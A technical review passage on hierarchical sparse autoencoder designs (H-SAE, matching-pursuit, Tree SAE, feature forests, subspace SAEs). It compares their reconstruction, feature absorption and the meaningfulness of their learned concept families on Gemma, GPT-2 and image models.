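$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} \Big( z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\text{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}}\,\mathbf{x}\big) \Big).$$

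The H-SAE computes it in four steps:

1. The top level scores all its latents and keeps the 32 highest, which form the set $\mathcal{K}$.
2. Each latent in $\mathcal{K}$ adds its direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, multiplied by its activation $z_j$.
3. The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ projects $\mathbf{x}$ into that latent's subspace, where the small SAE keeps only its strongest sublatent.
4. The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ maps the sublatent's output back to the full space, and the H-SAE adds it to the sum.

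This design follows the account of "corgi" as "dog" plus "corgi given dog". For a corgi, the top-level dog latent fires and adds the part that all dogs share. Its small SAE then selects the "corgi" sublatent and adds the offset for "corgi given dog". Keeping a single sublatent reflects the polytope theory, in which each breed is one corner. This works less well for a sentence that compares two breeds, because the dog latent can select only one of them.

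An ordinary TopK SAE can save a slot by storing the whole vector for a kind of bird in one latent, instead of using separate latents for "bird" and the kind. In an H-SAE, a parent and its sublatent also use only one slot, because only top-level latents count towards the limit. But absorption can still happen between two top-level latents. If "bird" has 16 sublatents and the text mentions 200 kinds of bird, some kinds may get top-level latents of their own, and "bird" may not activate on them.

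The training loss includes a second reconstruction error, for the top level alone, weighted at a tenth of the main one. Without it, the top latents might act only as switches for their small SAEs. A short calculation, not in the paper, suggests that this term also makes the parent hedge, like the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE. In the 3-4-5 family with equally common kinds and perpendicular offsets, the full H-SAE can reconstruct every animal exactly whether the parent points along the shared part or along the average of the three corners, because the sublatents can supply whatever is missing. The top level alone has a lower error with the average, so the second term favors that direction.

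### H-SAEs on Gemma 2-2B

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. They compared the H-SAEs with TopK SAEs trained on the same data.

The sublatents add little computation, since only 32 of the small SAEs run on each activation. With 16,384 top latents and 16 sublatents each, the dictionary gains 262,144 sublatents, but the small SAEs add less than 2% to the multiplications in the top-level encoder. H-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top latents. An H-SAE with 64 sublatents per top latent did about as well as a standard SAE that needed four times the computation.

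However, both kinds of SAE kept 32 top latents, so the H-SAE could have 64 active units per input and the standard SAE only 32. Some of the improvement probably comes from those extra units rather than from the hierarchy.

H-SAEs had less absorption on the first-letter test, and it grew more slowly with width. They also had fewer duplicate latents for different languages. To measure this, the researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. The English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE.

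The evidence for meaningful families consists mostly of examples. A top-level "marriage" latent had sublatents for divorce and engagement, a "question word" latent had "what", "where" and "who", and a Bay Area latent had one for Stanford. But Stanford is part of the Bay Area, not a kind of it, and divorce isn't a kind of marriage. The architecture only requires the child to appear with the parent, so it can't distinguish kinds from parts or other close associations.

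Muchane and colleagues also trained H-SAEs on Gemma's token vectors. These H-SAEs learned sensible families only after whitening, and without it the latents had no coherent meaning. But the researchers didn't whiten the layer-20 activations, only scaled them to length 1. The examples suggest that an H-SAE can still find some families in the layer-20 activation space, although the theory behind the design doesn't cover that space.

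### Subtract, then search again

The matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which *From Flat to Hierarchical* introduces, changes how the encoder chooses latents. An ordinary encoder scores every latent against the same activation. An MP-SAE works through the activation in steps, using decoder directions of length 1:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder $\mathbf{r}$.
2. Find the latent whose direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ has the largest dot product with $\mathbf{r}$.
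3. Set that latent's activation to $\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{r}$ and subtract $(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{d}_j$ from the remainder.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just chosen:

$$\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\big(\mathbf{r} - (\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{d}_j\big) = 0.$$

This guarantee covers only the latest direction chosen, because a later subtraction can bring back a component along an earlier one. In practice the remainder stays nearly perpendicular to every direction chosen so far. Each step also lowers the squared error by $(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{r})^2$, so users can run more steps after training without making the reconstruction worse.

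This procedure works well when the parent and offset are at right angles, because subtracting one leaves the other unchanged. For example, a dictionary might have one latent along the animal part of a bird in the 3-4-5 family and another along the bird offset. The encoder picks the offset first, because its length is 4 and the animal part's is 3, and then recovers the animal part exactly. It therefore picks the larger component first, which isn't always the more general one.

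If the two parts were at 60 degrees instead, the offset latent would fire first, with an activation of 5.5, and leave a remainder of length 2.6. That remainder is perpendicular to the offset, unlike the true animal part, which has length 3. An MP-SAE trained on such data could therefore learn perpendicular directions for features that are not perpendicular in the model.

The procedure also doesn't rule out corners. If the dictionary contains a latent along the whole bird vector, its dot product with the activation is 5, so the encoder picks it first and nothing remains for the animal latent to reconstruct. The corner saves a step here, as it saves a slot in a TopK SAE.

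The two published tests fit this analysis. *From Flat to Hierarchical* used artificial trees in which features at different levels were perpendicular and features at the same level could overlap. Of the SAEs tested, including a Matryoshka SAE, only the MP-SAE reproduced both patterns. But real activations may not have this geometry. Cao and colleagues found that MP-SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small reconstructed activations better than any other design they tried, but had more splitting and absorption than a plain TopK SAE. The MP-SAEs' latents were also harder to interpret.

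### Two tests for a parent

Cao and colleagues designed the Tree SAE in response to the false families described earlier, such as the time latent that seemed to be the parent of a political latent. Those pairs passed the usual test, which requires only that the parent fire whenever the child does.

They therefore add a reconstruction condition, which asks whether the parent's direction helps to build the child's concept. They train a linear probe to predict when the child fires and take its direction, $\mathbf{d}_c^*$, as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a parent $p$ and a child $c$ is

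$$\min\big(\mathbf{d}_c^*\cdot\mathbf{d}_p,\ \ \mathbf{d}_c^*\cdot\mathbf{d}_c\big).$$

If the probe recovers the full bird direction in the 3-4-5 example, the animal latent scores 3/5 and the offset latent 4/5, so the pair scores 0.6. If a corner latent for birds replaced the offset latent, it would score 1, but the pair would still score 0.6. The time latent's direction had little in common with the political probe, so that pair scored low. The condition therefore tests whether two latents are related, not whether the SAE stores the child as an offset.

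The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself either. One child of the time latent represented Monday, but its probe was slightly more similar to a latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", than to the time latent. The firing test rules out the prefix latent as a parent.

A Tree SAE arranges its latents in two or four layers and gives each one either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A child's activation counts only if its parent is active. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the first layer is trained to reconstruct the activation on its own, as are the first two layers together, and so on. This favours related parents, because an animal latent reduces the squared error on a bird from 25 to 16, while an unrelated latent doesn't reduce it. Each layer also has its own quota of active latents, so a child doesn't compete with its parent. A two-layer version with 32 active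 latents, for example, uses 26 in the first layer and 6 in the second.

A fixed tree would leave many latents dead under parents that rarely fire, so every few thousand steps the training procedure moves dead children to parents with a large total loss per child. For example, if three parents have losses of 12, 6 and 2 and there are four children to place, the first parent gets three, the second gets one and the third gets none.

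On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs with about 24,600 latents roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption and reconstructed the activations better. Cao and colleagues also counted the parent-child pairs that passed both of their tests, requiring both latents in each pair to be among the five most similar to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had far more such pairs than the other designs. This is a useful check that the method does what they intended, but the Tree SAE's gate guarantees that its pairs pass the first test, and they chose its loss to promote passing the second.

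They also report that parent and child decoder directions in a Tree SAE had an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.044, for pairs in which the child never fired without the parent. A corner in the 3-4-5 family would have a similarity of 0.6 with its parent, so these children look much more like offsets. But unrelated directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, so false pairs would have nearly the same similarity.

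Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs in the learned tree still fail the reconstruction condition, and that the rigid structure leaves more dead latents than in other SAEs.

### Forests and subspaces

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, also use the name "hierarchical SAE", but their design is quite different. They train four SAEs side by side, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and link them into a "feature forest". Every 5,000 steps, they assign each latent a parent, which is the most similar latent in the next smaller SAE. The 20% with the weakest matches stay unattached.

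An extra loss pushes each parent's contribution to the reconstruction towards the sum of its children's contributions. Training also occasionally swaps a parent for its children when computing the reconstruction. The children therefore replace the parent instead of adding to it. Since each SAE has to reconstruct the activation alone, a bird latent in the largest one would naturally be a corner. The parent can still fire, because it belongs to a different SAE with its own slots.

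On layer 13 of Gemma 2-2B, the largest SAE in the forest scored 0.92 on an absorption measure where 1 is best, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. The two explained almost the same share of the variance (71.0% and 71.2%). Luo and colleagues also used the same matching rule to build trees from separately trained SAEs. A language model that was shown examples for each parent-child pair labelled the pair as hierarchical more often in the jointly trained forest. Parents and children also fired together more often in the forest, though the extra loss encourages this, and a child could still fire without its parent.

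Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE (SASA) instead makes each latent a block of several directions. The encoder measures the length of the activation within each block and keeps the blocks where it is longest. One block can then represent a continuum such as the days of the week, or a whole family without separate latents for the children, and training does not favor narrower latents. A penalty discourages blocks from using more dimensions than necessary.

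Dalili and Mahdavi trained a SASA and several ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 Small with the same data. Mean absorption on the first-letter test was 4.6% for the SASA and 11.4% for the best ordinary design, a TopK SAE. Their automated interpretability scores were almost the same. One SASA block of six directions responded to days, months, seasons and years. Earlier researchers needed 35 latents of an ordinary SAE to cover days, months and years.

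The drawback is that a block doesn't identify its members. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, in a simplified setting, the best block is unique only up to a rotation, so its individual directions are arbitrary. Someone who wants to know which day the model represents has to analyse the subspace separately. An H-SAE's sublatents would identify the members if they are interpretable.

### Do the learned trees mean anything?

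*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. The SAEs were trained on activations from two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and from a multimodal language model, Gemma 4 E2B, at the positions that represent image patches. Because all the data came from images, the findings may not carry over to text.

They first set out what a good hierarchy requires, beyond latents that people can interpret, and chose a measure for each requirement:

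| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| A child is more specific than its parent | Whether the child's images resemble each other more than the parent's do |
| Siblings are related | Similarity between the siblings' most typical images |
| A child implies its parent | Share of the child's firings on which the parent fires |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of joint firings on which this is true |
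| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's firings with at least one active child |
| Parent and child get stronger together | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's |

They checked the first two measures on ImageNet, a labelled image collection with a known hierarchy. The child category was more specific than its parent in 94% of ImageNet's parent-child pairs.

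All the SAEs had about 6,100 latents, with 64 active per input. Most don't define families, so Grandien and colleagues treated one latent as another's parent if it fired on at least 90% of the child's firings, weighted by how strongly the child fired. They then removed isolated fragments and latents with an implausible number of children. A latent could have several parents. For the H-SAE, they used its built-in families.

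On CLIP, even the plain TopK SAE contained reasonable families, which covered about a third of its latents. Children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. The best results came from a Matryoshka variant that nests limits on the number of active latents instead of dictionary sizes. It was the only design with many families more than two levels deep. One of its families had birds at the top, chickens below, and roosters, hens and eggs below those. (The birds also included angels, presumably because of their wings.)

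The two designs meant for hierarchies did poorly. The MP-SAE produced no families on CLIP, because similar latents rarely fired together. We would expect this if one corner leaves nothing for its parent to explain. The H-SAE's families scored well on firing, as the architecture guarantees, but its children were almost never more specific than their parents. For example, one parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

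The H-SAE may have failed partly because it was small. To keep the total number of latents equal, Grandien and colleagues gave it only 361 parents with 16 children each. With 32 parents active on every image, the average parent fired on about 9% of images, compared with about 0.2% of inputs in the Gemma H-SAE with 16,384 top latents. A parent that fires on 9% of images is broad, so its children are likely to be hard to interpret. The test therefore shows that an H-SAE can produce meaningless families, but not that the larger H-SAEs on text do so.

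The test also gives a fairer comparison of reconstruction, which was missing for Gemma 2-2B. With equal numbers of active latents, the H-SAE left 11.5% of the variance in CLIP unexplained, compared with 11.0% for the TopK SAE. On DINOv2, the figures were 26% and 20%. The hierarchy still saves computation, but on this evidence it doesn't improve reconstruction by itself.

Grandien and colleagues also describe "soft" absorption, in which a parent still fires but gets weaker as its child gets stronger. This resembles the partial absorption in the toy models. Every design, including the Matryoshka SAEs, had many families in which parent and child activations were negatively correlated.

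Their rule that a parent should be at least as strong as its child is less convincing. In the 3-4-5 example, the parent fires at 3 and the child at 4 in a perfect dictionary of a parent and offsets, so that dictionary would break the rule on every bird. A low score on this measure may just mean that the offsets are long.

### Families by construction

An H-SAE with 361 parents and 16 sublatents per parent has 361 families of 16, whatever the data. A parent for seasons gets as many sublatents as a parent for countries. If we trained the H-SAE on activations with no hierarchy, it would still assign 16 children to every parent, and no child would ever fire without its parent. The same is true of the attached children in a Tree SAE. A perfect score for "the child implies the parent" therefore follows from the architecture and is not evidence about the language model.

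Good reconstruction doesn't show that the families are meaningful, because the sublatents add capacity even if they aren't. Attractive examples don't show it either when researchers select them from thousands of latents. Muchane and colleagues avoided general interpretability scores because earlier work had found them misleading, particularly for abstract features.

Several controls could help, though none of the papers on these designs reports a full set:

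- **Random gates.** Let the small SAEs run on random inputs, as often as before, and train them again. If reconstruction improves just as much, the gain comes from capacity.
- **Data without a hierarchy.** Train the same architecture on artificial features that occur independently, or on activations from an untrained language model. Judges who don't know the source should rate the real families as more coherent.
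- **Swapped children.** Exchange children between parents that fire about equally often, then compare both versions with WordNet or with human judgments.
- **Repeated training.** Check whether "owl" ends up under "bird" again when training starts from different random weights.
- **Interventions.** Add the "owl" offset to the model's activation. It should favour owls over other birds without changing the odds of "dog" relative to "car".

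Luo and colleagues showed that training SAEs jointly produces more convincing families than training them separately and matching their latents afterwards, but both methods would attach most latents to some parent even if the model had no hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues found that the size and depth of their graphs varied little between training runs, which is a weaker result than finding the same families each time.

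The best evidence against the objection so far comes from the plain TopK SAE on CLIP. Its training did not require a tree, but its latents still formed families with specific children and similar siblings. This suggests that the activations of at least one image model contain some hierarchy. It is still uncertain whether the designs that impose a tree recover that hierarchy or a different one.

### Concepts with several parents

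A strict tree gives every concept one parent, but many concepts have more. A chicken is a bird and a food, and a queen is a woman and a monarch. In a Tree SAE or a feature forest, a "chicken" latent would have to go under either "bird" or "food". The choice matters more in a Tree SAE, because a "chicken" latent under "bird" can't fire on a recipe unless the "bird" latent also fires.

An H-SAE can handle such cases by duplicating sublatents. Several top-level latents fire on each input, so "bird" and "food" can both be active and each can have its own chicken sublatent. When Muchane and colleagues ran an H-SAE on the token "Queen", it activated separate top-level latents for kings, for women and for words that start with "qu". Duplication works for reconstruction, but nothing in the dictionary links the copies. A distinction that cuts across families, such as "young", would also need a separate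 sublatent under dogs, another under cats and so on.

Grandien and colleagues' graphs suggest that multiple parents are common. In the Matryoshka variant with the best families, about 2,970 latents had at least one parent, and there were 6,170 parent-child links. That is an average of about two parents per child, compared with exactly one in the H-SAE. Some of these links are probably false, since the graph relies mainly on the firing test that Cao and colleagues criticise. Near-duplicate latents would also inflate the number of links, because a child of one copy often counts as a child of the other.

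Even a real second parent may not correspond to a WordNet category. In the same SAE, one latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These share a word rather than a category, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on images with captions. A tree based on WordNet would separate billiard tables from swimming pools, although the image model evidently represents something they have in common.
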